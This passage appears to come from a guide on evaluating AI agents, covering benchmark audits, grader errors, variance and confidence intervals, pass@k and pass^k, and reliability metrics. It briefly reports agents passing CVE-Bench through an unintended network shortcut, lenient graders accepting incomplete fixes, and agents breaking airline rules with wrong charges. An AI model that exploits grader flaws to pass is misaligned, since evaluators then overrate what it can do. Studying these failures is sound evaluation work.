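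The reference check can miss an error if the reference program also generated the expected answers, because it then compares the program with itself. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tests agents on rebuilding old software, describes a timing error that went unnoticed for this reason until three language models produced identical logs that ran one step ahead of the expected ones. Such agreement is a good reason to investigate, though the models could also share a mistake. In this case, an example in the software's specification contradicted the expected answers.

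### When every run fails

If a strong agent fails a task in every one of many runs, Anthropic advises suspecting the task before the agent. METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, found tasks that told the agent to reach a certain score when the grader required it to exceed that score. Agents that followed the instructions failed, doing worse than agents that ignored the target. In Terminal-Bench, some tasks asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests checked for it at a specific path.

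Five failures in five runs, as in the invented shop, are much weaker evidence. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has about a 33% chance of failing all five runs. Over 100 runs, even an agent that solves the task 5% of the time has only a 0.6% chance of failing every run.

To find out whether the task is just too hard, the team should run the reference solution next. If it fails, the task or the grader is broken. If it passes, someone still needs to check that the agent was told everything the grader requires, since the person who wrote the reference solution may have known a file path that the agent wasn't given.

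Unexpected successes should be checked as carefully as failures. In CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on websites, agents consistently passed one type of attack. Zhu and colleagues found that the agents could contact the target server directly over the test's internal network, which the grader counted as a successful attack. A team that investigates only failures will mostly find mistakes that lowered the score, so its corrections will raise it.

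### Audits of published benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues built the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from a review of 17 benchmarks and applied it to ten of them. Seven had flaws in how they graded results, and seven had flawed tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant skill or fail despite having it. All ten had gaps in their reporting. Some errors raised scores and others lowered them. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the rate of correct code by 31 points. In the browser section of OSWorld, a test of desktop use, website changes since the benchmark's release had broken 13 of 46 tasks, which lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points.

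SWE-bench Verified was supposed to have few such problems, because three experts had reviewed each of its 500 tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of them, each reviewed by at least six engineers. The engineers found serious problems in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the task never mentioned, so correct solutions without it failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked functions that the task didn't describe. One task described a single bug, but its tests checked the fixes for three.

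The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs, and unfair tasks are more likely to end up in such a sample. About 82 of these tasks were flawed, which is 16% of the full 500, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. OpenAI also helped create the benchmark and sells models that are tested on it, so its audit was not independent.

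A pass on an unfair task can be suspicious too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes, which suggests it had seen the information in training.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. In the audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decisions, judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, five engineers to each, and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the estimate leaves out any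 broken tasks among them.

Some of the 30% of tasks described as broken could still be passed. The best model had passed 80.3% of all tasks, but the maximum would have been 70% if every broken task were impossible. Some tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete fixes. Dividing a published score by 70% therefore would not correct it.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked 150 runs scored as failures on five benchmarks of web and desktop tasks. They judged 15.3% of these verdicts wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the runs, the grader had rejected a valid result, and in 4.7% the task was broken. One broken task called for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The researchers found no wrong verdicts among 24 runs from WorkArena, but this is a small sample. WorkArena's graders check database records,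 much as the shop's do.

Their audit sampled only failures, so it cannot show how often graders pass wrong results. Zhang and colleagues tested for this error on DeepSWE, a set of coding tasks, by removing one block of changes at a time from each task's correct solution. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete solution still got full marks.

AI agents now do some of this auditing. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues ran an auditing agent on 168 benchmarks (*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, 2026), and it reported critical problems in over 25.7% of tasks. Such reports also need checking. On another benchmark, Zhang and colleagues' auditing agent reported 723 problems, but only 158 remained after a second agent tried to refute them. Zhang and colleagues then tested 70 by running a counterexample, which confirmed 36 and refuted 2. Most of the others were inconclusive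 because the reference solution did not get full marks in their setup.

### Correcting for a model grader's errors

A team usually can't correct a model grader's mistakes one by one, but it can measure how often they happen. *Sensitivity* is the probability that the grader passes a run that truly succeeded, and *specificity* is the probability that it fails a run that truly failed.

Suppose a model had graded the invented shop's 300 runs and passed 240, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. It then passes 95% of the real successes and 30% of the real failures:

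observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders. For the shop, it gives a success rate of (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.65, or about 77%. That means about 231 runs succeeded, and the grader passed 219 of them. It also passed 21 of the roughly 69 runs that failed.

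With this grader, the uncorrected score is too high if the true rate is below about 86% and too low if it is above that. The grader also makes differences look smaller, so a real improvement of 10 points would appear as 6.5.

### The cost of few human labels

The team has to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity by comparing its verdicts with human ones. Suppose employees review 60 runs from an earlier test and judge that 40 succeeded and 20 failed. The grader passes 38 of the successes and fails 14 of the failures, so its estimated sensitivity is 0.95 and its estimated specificity is 0.70. If the grader had judged just one of the 20 failures differently, the corrected rate would change by almost 2 points.

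Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance includes this uncertainty. Its square root is the standard error:

standard error = √[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the observed rate from n runs, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ is the sensitivity, q₀ is the specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of human-labelled successes and failures. For the shop, the standard error is 6.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 90%. If the team knew the sensitivity and specificity exactly, the standard error would be 3.6 points.

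Adding labels would reduce the standard error more than adding runs. With 30,000 runs and the same 60 labels, it would fall only to 5.5 points, while with the original 300 runs and 600 labels, it would fall to 4.0. The formula treats runs as independent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also assumes that the labelled sample is independent of the test sample, which is why the employees grade runs from an earlier test. Lee and colleagues treat the human verdicts as the truth, so the correction cannot remove the employees' mistakes.

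### When the grader's errors differ between agents

To avoid the expense of more labelling, a team can measure the grader's errors on one agent and reuse the figures for another, but only if the grader makes the same errors with both.

Suppose the shop has a second agent whose true success rate is also 77%, but whose closing messages sound more convincing. The grader passes 50% of this agent's failures instead of 30%, so its observed success rate is about 85%. Correcting that rate with the first agent's specificity gives 84%. The two agents are equally good, but their uncorrected scores differ by about 5 points and their corrected scores by 7. The correction makes the comparison worse because it divides the gap between the observed rates by 0.65.

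Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points better, but two model graders, both much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's, put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model made the intervals too wide to be useful.

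Biology was an extreme case, but the shared correction also failed in mathematics. The two models were almost tied there and the graders' error rates did not clearly differ, yet the correction put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero.

Fiedler recommends measuring sensitivity and specificity for each model and publishing them with their intervals. If these rates are low or differ between models, he advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing whichever method gives the most favourable estimate. The invented shop avoids most of this problem by checking results with a database query, so the team needs a model grader only for questions that code can't answer, such as whether the agent explained the refund clearly.

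## Estimating a success rate from repeated runs

Once the invented shop's team trusts its graders, it can accept that 240 of the 300 runs succeeded, but it still has to estimate how far this 80% may be from the rate it wants to know. The earlier standard error of 2.3 points assumed 300 independent runs. The team actually ran 60 tasks five times each, so the correct standard error is either 1.8 or 3.7 points, depending on which rate it wants to know.

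### These 60 tasks or customers' problems in general

If the team only wants to know how often the agent succeeds on these 60 tasks, chance affects only the runs, and with enough reruns the team could estimate the rate as precisely as it liked. More often, the team wants to know how the agent will handle customers' messages, most of which are not among the 60. The tasks are then a sample, and a different 60 would have been a little easier or harder.

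In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) set out this second view for language models, treating the questions in an evaluation as random draws from a much larger, unseen population. The assumption is reasonable if the shop drew its tasks at random from past customer messages. If the engineers made up the tasks, the formulas below still give a number, but that number does not account for how the engineers' tasks differ from what customers write.

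*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives two cases in which only the specific questions matter: a driving theory test with published questions, and important unsolved problems. In most other evaluations, even an agent that always gives the same answers has a standard error. If it gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, its score on another 100 questions of the same kind would typically differ from 50 by about 5.

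Published error bars sometimes leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. Wang criticises the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench for basing its confidence intervals only on the variation between runs. This omission can substantially understate the uncertainty. In the SWE-bench experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview's scores had a standard deviation of 1.0 point between passes. But as an estimate of the success rate on software issues in general, a single pass with a score of 31.4% on 500 tasks has a standard error of at least 2.1 points.

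### How the variance splits

The variance of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from the mean. For the shop, a successful run counts as 1 and a failed run as 0. Each task has its own probability of success, p, and the results of repeated runs of that task have a variance of p(1 − p). This variance is zero if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and largest, at 0.25, if it succeeds half the time.

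Let W be the average of p(1 − p) over all tasks, which measures how much results vary between runs of the same task. Let B be the variance of p across tasks, which measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty. If someone picks a task at random and runs it once, the result has a variance of B + W.

Averaging k runs of the task reduces W to W/k but leaves B as it was, because rerunning a hard task does not make it easier. The task's average therefore has a variance of B + W/k. Averaging over n independently drawn tasks divides all of this by n, and the square root gives the standard error:

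standard error = √( B/n + W/(nk) )

For the invented shop, assume that B = 0.06 and W = 0.10. They sum to 0.16, which is 0.8 × 0.2, as it must be for an overall success rate of 80%. For example, B and W would have these values if the agent always solved 36 of the tasks and solved each of the other 24 half the time.

| Rate the team wants to know | Runs | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
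| Customers' problems in general | 60 tasks, 5 runs each | √(0.06/60 + 0.10/300) | 3.7 points |
| These 60 tasks only | 60 tasks, 5 runs each | √(0.10/300) | 1.8 points |
| Customers' problems in general | 60 tasks, unlimited runs | √(0.06/60) | 3.2 points |
| Customers' problems in general | 300 tasks, 1 run each | √(0.16/300) | 2.3 points |

The 2.3 points in the last row would be correct if the team had written 300 different tasks. With 60 tasks, that figure understates the uncertainty about customers' problems in general and overstates the uncertainty about the 60 tasks themselves. It gives a 95% interval of 75.5% to 84.5%, but the correct interval for customers' problems is about 73% to 87%. Intervals calculated the narrower way would contain the true rate for customers' problems only about 78% of the time.

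The gain from reruns also shrinks quickly. With one run per task, the standard error is 5.2 points. Five runs reduce it to 3.7 and twenty to 3.3. It cannot fall below 3.2, however often the team reruns the same tasks. Miller advises adding runs until W/k is much smaller than B, since further runs then make little difference.

He also warns against lowering the temperature to get a smaller standard error. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, it gets each question either always right or always wrong. W falls to 0, but B, the part of the variance that reruns cannot reduce, triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score, and it usually leaves some variation between an agent's runs.

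### Getting the two variances from the results

To calculate the standard error for customers' problems in general, the team can take the variance of the 60 tasks' observed success rates, divide it by 60 and take the square root. It does not need to know B and W separately. In the shop's results, the variance is 0.08, so the standard error is √(0.08/60), or 3.7 percentage points. The method also works with a single run per task.

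To plan the next evaluation, however, the team needs both values, which requires at least two runs per task. It first estimates W. For each task, it calculates r(1 − r), where r is the observed success rate over five runs, and multiplies by 5/4 because five results lie closer to their own average than to the task's true probability. The estimate of W is the mean of these figures over the 60 tasks, here 0.10.

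The variance of the observed rates, 0.08, overestimates B because luck would give the tasks different rates over five runs even if they were all equally hard. The team therefore subtracts W/k = 0.10/5 = 0.02 and gets 0.06. Skipping this correction can cause a large error. Wang compared pairs of models on MATH500 with five answers per question and estimated how much the difference between the two models varied from question to question. Without the correction, that estimate was typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

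W is better estimated from the results on individual tasks than from the spread of total scores across the five passes, because five totals are very few for estimating a variance. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions with five answers each, estimates from the totals had about 500 times the variance of estimates from the individual questions. The harness should therefore save every run's result under its task, not just the totals.

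### Clustered standard errors

Runs of the same task are one example of a *cluster*, a group of results that tend to be alike because they share something. Questions about the same passage of text are another. Miller took the usual remedy from the social sciences, where researchers face the same problem with, for example, pupils from the same school. His *clustered standard error* is

√( SE² + (1/N²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) )

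Here SE is the ordinary standard error, N is the number of results, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different results i and j from the same cluster. If two results in a cluster are both above or both below the average, the product of their differences from it is positive and the standard error grows. If the results in a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains. With each task as a cluster of five runs, the formula raises the shop's standard error from 2.3 points to 3.7, matching the result calculated from the 60 task rates.

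Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic's models on three sets of questions. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the correct, clustered standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary one of 0.44. The ratio was 1.9 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems translated into several languages, and 1.1 on RACE-H, another reading test with only three or four questions per passage.

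In its summary of the paper, Anthropic recommends clustering on the unit that the test's builders drew at random. If the shop's team drew customers at random and turned each customer's last three complaints into tasks, each customer would be a cluster containing all 15 runs of the three tasks.

### The intraclass correlation

The *intraclass correlation*, often written ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. With tasks as clusters it is

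ρ = B / (B + W)

which is 0.06/0.16 = 0.375 for the shop. It equals 0 if all tasks are equally hard and 1 if the agent either always or never solves each task. It also tells the team how much its repeated runs are worth. Compared with the same number of independent runs, k runs per task multiply the variance by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, a factor called the *design effect*. The shop's is 1 + 4 × 0.375 = 2.5, so its 300 runs are worth 120 independent ones.

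In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues measured ρ on two benchmarks, running most models 64 times on each question. GAIA has 165 questions that need reasoning and tools, at three levels of difficulty. FRAMES requires the agent to combine facts from several documents, and the researchers used 50 of its questions. On GAIA, ρ ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o with web search at the hardest level to 0.774 for GPT-5 with web search at the easiest. On FRAMES, it ranged from 0.496 to 0.735. These models are old, but the shop's invented 0.375 is within the GAIA range.

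The hardest level of GAIA also shows how little reruns help when there are few tasks. GPT-5 succeeded in 44.2% of 1,664 runs (64 on each of 26 questions), but the 95% interval still ran from 28.1% to 60.4%. One formula in the paper divides by the total number of runs, as if all were independent, and would have given an interval from about 42% to 47%. The published intervals fit the paper's later formula, which uses B and W.

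Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting ρ as a measure of consistency and trusting a gain in accuracy only if ρ rises too. Their own results are a good reason not to. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, ρ rose from 0.304 to 0.629 at GAIA's hardest level, and they conclude that GPT-5 was more consistent. But the published values of B and ρ imply that W also rose, from about 0.04 to 0.09, which means GPT-5 was less consistent. GPT-4o solved only 6.6% of these questions, so it failed consistently. Its ρ was low because almost all the questions were too hard for it, which left little difference between them. On FRAMES the two measures did agree, since GPT-5 had a lower ρ than GPT-4o and a larger W (about 0.09 against 0.06). A team that wants to know whether its agent is consistent should look at W, and use ρ for planning.

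Estimates of ρ from few runs also tend to be too high unless the team subtracts W/k from the variance of the task rates. Mustahsan and colleagues' formula omits this correction. The omission probably explains most of the drop in their estimate for GPT-4o at the hardest level, from 0.428 with two runs per question to 0.304 with 64.

### When tasks share a template

The formula with B and W assumes that the 60 tasks are independent of one another. Teams often write tasks from templates, though. Suppose the shop's tasks came from 12 templates, such as "item arrived broken", with five variants of each that differ only in the product and the price. If half of B lay between templates and half between variants of one template, the variance would have three parts:

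0.03/12 + 0.03/60 + 0.10/300 = 0.0033

The standard error would be 5.8 points instead of 3.7. The cluster is now the template, with 25 runs in each.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template has many versions with different names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and scored a small model on them. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points with 10 variants from each of 10 templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, so with 10 templates it contained the correct score only 51% of the time.

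The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. For a typical agent, differences between projects accounted for only 3.4% of the variance. Still, 40 tasks from two projects gave a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 tasks drawn at random. The tasks from two projects were therefore about as informative as 26 random tasks.

Clustered standard errors are unreliable with so few clusters, because a handful of templates is too few to estimate how much templates differ. Qiu tested a closely related method, the *cluster bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws whole clusters from the results and measures how much the score changes. Its 95% intervals contained the correct score 85% of the time with 10 templates and 53% of the time with two software projects. With one project, the intervals never contained the correct score, because every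 draw returned the same project and the score never changed.

His remedy is to take ρ from other results, such as a pilot or earlier agents' scores on the same benchmark, and multiply the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. With 10 variants per template and a ρ of 0.74 from a pilot, the multiplier was √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.8, which raised the standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. Across the concentrated samples from both benchmarks, the widened intervals contained the correct score 93% to 98% of the time. On SWE-bench, published results from three earlier submissions were almost as useful for planning as results from ten. But they predicted ρ for a typical submission, and ρ varied considerably between submissions.

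Not every grouping calls for a wider interval. Qiu grouped the MATH-500 problems by subject and difficulty and found a large design effect only when the mix of groups changed from draw to draw. The shop could therefore fix the proportions of broken items, late deliveries and wrong sizes to match its real messages. Differences between these categories would no longer add to the error, and the team would need to cluster only on what still varied by chance.

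### Intervals for small samples

Every interval so far has used the *normal approximation*, extending 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. With few results or a rate near 0% or 100%, the approximation can give absurd intervals. Suppose the shop had only 20 tasks, ran each once, and all 20 runs succeeded. The estimated standard error would be √(1 × 0 / 20) = 0, and the interval would run from 100% to 100%. With 19 successes, the interval would extend to almost 105%.

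Three other methods avoid this. The *Wilson interval* contains every true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from p instead of from the observed rate. For an observed rate r in n runs, and z = 1.96, its limits are

[ r + z²/(2n) ± z √( r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

The *exact binomial interval*, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses the probability of each number of successes directly. It excludes a success rate only if, at that rate, the probability of getting at least as many successes as observed, or of getting at most as many, is below 2.5%. If all 20 of 20 runs succeed, the lower limit is the rate p at which p²⁰ = 0.025, or 83.2%.

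A *Bayesian interval* starts from a *prior*, which describes how plausible each rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. If all rates from 0% to 100% seemed equally plausible, then after S successes in n runs the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S), and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Unlike the others, a Bayesian interval can be read as having a 95% probability of containing the true rate, if one accepts the prior.

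| Method | 16 successes in 20 | 20 successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 62.5% to 97.5% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 58.4% to 91.9% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Exact binomial | 56.3% to 94.3% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally plausible | 58.1% to 91.8% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions should not use the normal approximation. They found both kinds of absurd interval in real results from a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. They also simulated 80,000 evaluations with between 3 and 100 questions and known true rates, and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. An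 ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the individual results, also did badly. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every size, while exact intervals were wider than necessary.

The simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because it drew the true rates from the same even spread that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tested the method on rates that didn't match this assumption, and it still generally did no worse than the normal approximation. They accept that the approximation works with thousands of questions but don't say exactly how many it needs. Miller recommends it for evaluations with many questions, and Wang considers just over 100 enough. For a single success rate, the disagreement matters little in practice, because the Wilson interval takes one line of code in SciPy, a free Python library, and works just as well on large samples.

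For the shop, accounting for the repeated runs matters more than the choice of formula. At 100 questions, the normal approximation missed the true rate 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, whereas treating the shop's 300 runs as independent would miss it about 22% of the time. A Wilson interval for 240 successes in 300 runs would also wrongly assume independent results. The team can get a reasonable approximation by treating its 300 runs as 120 independent ones. For 96 successes in 120 runs, the Wilson interval is 72.0% to 86.2%.

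Even this is rough when there are few clusters, because ρ is also uncertain. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulation of clustered questions, both ordinary and clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow on small samples. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. If every run succeeds, ρ can't be estimated from the results because they don't vary. In that case, it is safest to count tasks instead of runs.

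### Dividing a budget between tasks and runs

If the team can do only a fixed number of runs and has plenty of tasks, it should run as many different tasks as possible once each. Because nk is fixed, W/(nk) is the same however the team divides the runs, and only B/n changes. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues with 400 runs and B five times W, the standard error is 68% lower with 100 tasks run 4 times each than with 10 tasks run 40 times each. Their measured values of ρ imply that B was at most about 3.4 times W, but the advice holds for any ratio. With the shop's values, the standard error would still be 63% lower.

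Adding variants of an existing template reduces the standard deviation much less than adding new templates. In Qiu's mathematics problems, going from 5 to 10 variants per template would have lowered it by only about 2%.

In practice, a new task usually costs more than another run, because someone has to write it, solve it and check its grader. If each task costs c_t to build and each run costs c_r, the total cost is n(c_t + k c_r). For a given total, the standard error is smallest when

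k = √( (W/B) × (c_t/c_r) )

Suppose writing a task costs the invented shop $30 and each run costs $2. Then k = √(1.67 × 15) = 5, the number of runs per task the team chose. The 60 tasks and 300 runs cost $2,400. For the same money, the team could have run 75 tasks once each, with a standard error of 4.6 points, or 34 tasks 20 times each, with a standard error of 4.4 points. With that budget, any k from 3 to 10 would have kept the standard error below 3.9 points, so a rough guess at B and W is good enough. Writing 300 tasks and running each once would have reduced the standard error to 2.3 points but cost $9,600.

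If the tasks already exist, as in a public benchmark, c_t is only the cost of setting one up, and the best k is often 1 until the tasks run out. After that, only reruns can reduce the error, and they can remove at most the W part. Some tasks are so expensive that many reruns are worthwhile. If a specialist needed a day to build each one and a task cost 240 times as much as a run, the best choice for the shop's values of B and W would be 20 runs per task.

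Repeated runs are also worthwhile when the team cares about the exact tasks being tested, as with a regression suite. B then drops out, so it no longer limits the benefit of each additional run. The same is largely true when the team compares two versions of the agent on the same tasks, because both versions face the same hard and easy ones. A team that wants to know how often the agent will solve one particular task has to run that task many times.

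## What an average success rate leaves out

Suppose two agents both succeed in 50% of their runs on the same tasks. The first always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while the second has a 50% chance of solving each task in any run. If each task is run three times, the first agent solves 50% of the tasks in all three runs, but the second solves only 12.5% (0.5³) in all three. If one success in three runs is enough, the first agent still solves 50%, and the second solves 87.5% (1 − 0.5³).

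A developer can't tell from the average success rate alone whether an agent fails the same tasks every time or may fail any task on a given run. In the first case, the developer can investigate those tasks or send them to a person. In the second, nobody knows in advance when to step in.

### At least one success, or success every time

*pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed, each averaged over the tasks. When k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. Bjarnason and colleagues credit pass@k to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on language models trained on code, and pass^k to the 2024 paper on τ-bench.

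Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that must work every time. A programmer can let an agent write five patches and keep one that passes the tests. This works only if something can recognise the good patch and the failed attempts do no damage. The invented shop meets neither condition. A customer who has received $46 for a $64 lamp gains nothing from a later run that would have paid the right amount, so the shop should use pass^k.

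To estimate both measures, the team runs each task m times, with m at least k, and counts the successes, c. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a (zero if b is larger than a), the estimates for one task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Pass^3 is the chance that an agent succeeds in all three of three runs at the same task. Testers estimate it for each task, then average the estimates over all tasks. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs at a task, there are ten ways to choose three of those runs, and four of them contain only successes, so the estimate for that task is 0.4.

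These estimates are *unbiased*, meaning they are neither too high nor too low on average. Cubing the observed success rate would give 0.8³, or 0.51, but that method is biased upward. If an agent solves a task half the time, its true pass^3 is 12.5%, but the cubed rate from five runs averages 20%.

### Why a power of the average is wrong

In a guide, Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs, so its probability of passing three in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. This calculation holds for a whole set of tasks only if they all have the same success rate, and Anthropic notes that rates differ between tasks.

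In the invented shop, the agent's average success rate is 80%. Suppose, as before, that it always solves 36 of the 60 tasks and solves the other 24 half the time. Then pass^3 is (36 + 24 × 0.125)/60, or 65%. If the agent instead had an 80% chance of solving each task, pass^3 would be 0.8³, or 51%. With the original split, pass^k would never fall below 60%, however large k is, because the agent always solves those 36 tasks.

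Raising the average success rate to the power k underestimates pass^k whenever tasks differ in difficulty, because easy tasks tend to succeed on every run. For k = 2, the error is exactly B, the variance of the success probabilities across tasks. Squaring the shop's average gives 0.64, and its B is 0.06, so its pass^2 is 0.70, or 70%. For pass@k, the estimate from the average is too high, because hard tasks tend to fail on every run.

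The 51% is the probability that the agent helps three customers whose problems are drawn independently at random, whereas pass^3 is the probability that it helps three customers who all have the same problem.

Bjarnason and colleagues' SWE-bench results show how large the error can be. Each agent ran every task ten times:

| | DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | Devstral-2 in nano-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate (pass@1) | 34.4% | 63.5% |
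| pass@5 | 52.9% | 76.2% |
| pass@5 if all tasks were equally hard | 87.9% | 99.4% |
| pass^5 | 15.5% | 49.1% |
| pass^5 if all tasks were equally hard | 0.5% | 10.3% |

The difference between pass@5 and pass^5 is the share of tasks on which five runs would typically include both successes and failures. It is 37.4% for DeepSWE-preview and 27.1% for Devstral-2. DeepSWE-preview's pass^5 is less than half of its success rate, while Devstral-2's is about three quarters of its own.

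Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that stronger models solve tasks more consistently, but the surrounding software also affects consistency. In R2E-Gym at temperature 0, Devstral-2 succeeded in 35.4% of runs, and its pass@5 was 24.9 points higher. In nano-agent, the gap was 12.7 points.

pass^k is also harder to estimate than the average. With the shop's 60 tasks and five runs each, its pass^3 of 65% has a standard error of 5.8 points, compared with 3.7 for the success rate.

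### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeated success is only part of what people mean by reliability in an agent. Rabanser and colleagues take four dimensions of reliability from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and measure them with twelve metrics. Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost a similar amount. Robustness is the share of an agent's accuracy (its average success rate) that remains when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are.

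For a task with an observed success rate r, outcome consistency is

(2r − 1)²

The score is 1 − 4r(1 − r), where r is the fraction of runs that succeed. It is 1 if all runs agree, 0 if half of them succeed, and 0.36 if four in five succeed. The score is a rescaled version of r(1 − r), the variance between runs of the same task. An agent that fails every time also scores 1.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 others with known errors. Each agent ran every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. The researchers also gave the agents five paraphrases of each task, made tool calls fail with 20% probability, and changed field names and date formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from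 0 to 100.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores, averaged over the two benchmarks. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87 and outcome consistency from 0.55 to 0.87. When tools failed, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy, but only two did so when the instructions were reworded. Every agent was more consistent in the kinds of action it took than in the order it took them.

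Two of the agents are a less extreme version of the invented pair from the start of this section. Their accuracies are almost identical, at 50.3% and 49.9%, but their outcome consistencies are 0.55 and 0.67.

The overall score is the mean of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average can hide rare but severe harm. For example, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the agent broke at least one rule in about 6% of airline tasks, yet its safety score was 0.96. Including that score would have raised its overall reliability from 0.89 to 0.90. A language model judged these violations, so the 6% is uncertain. Across all agents, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

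### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues' main claim is that accuracy rose quickly over 24 months of model releases while reliability improved only slightly. They report moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

The apparent size of the lag depends partly on the metrics. The agent with the lowest accuracy, 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80 and a robustness of 0.92. It fails many tasks every time, which counts as consistent, and it has little accuracy to lose when conditions get worse. Its overall reliability is therefore 0.69. The most reliable agent scores 0.87, which is 58% of the way from 0.69 to the maximum of 1. Its accuracy, 74.6%, is 70% of the way from 16.7% to 100%. By this comparison, reliability still lags accuracy, but by much less than the raw scores suggest.

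Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* also shows the effect within one benchmark. It lists one agent with 20.0% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.72, and another with 74.7% and 0.64. Few users would prefer the first agent despite its higher consistency. For them, pass^k is more informative than outcome consistency because it counts only consistent success.

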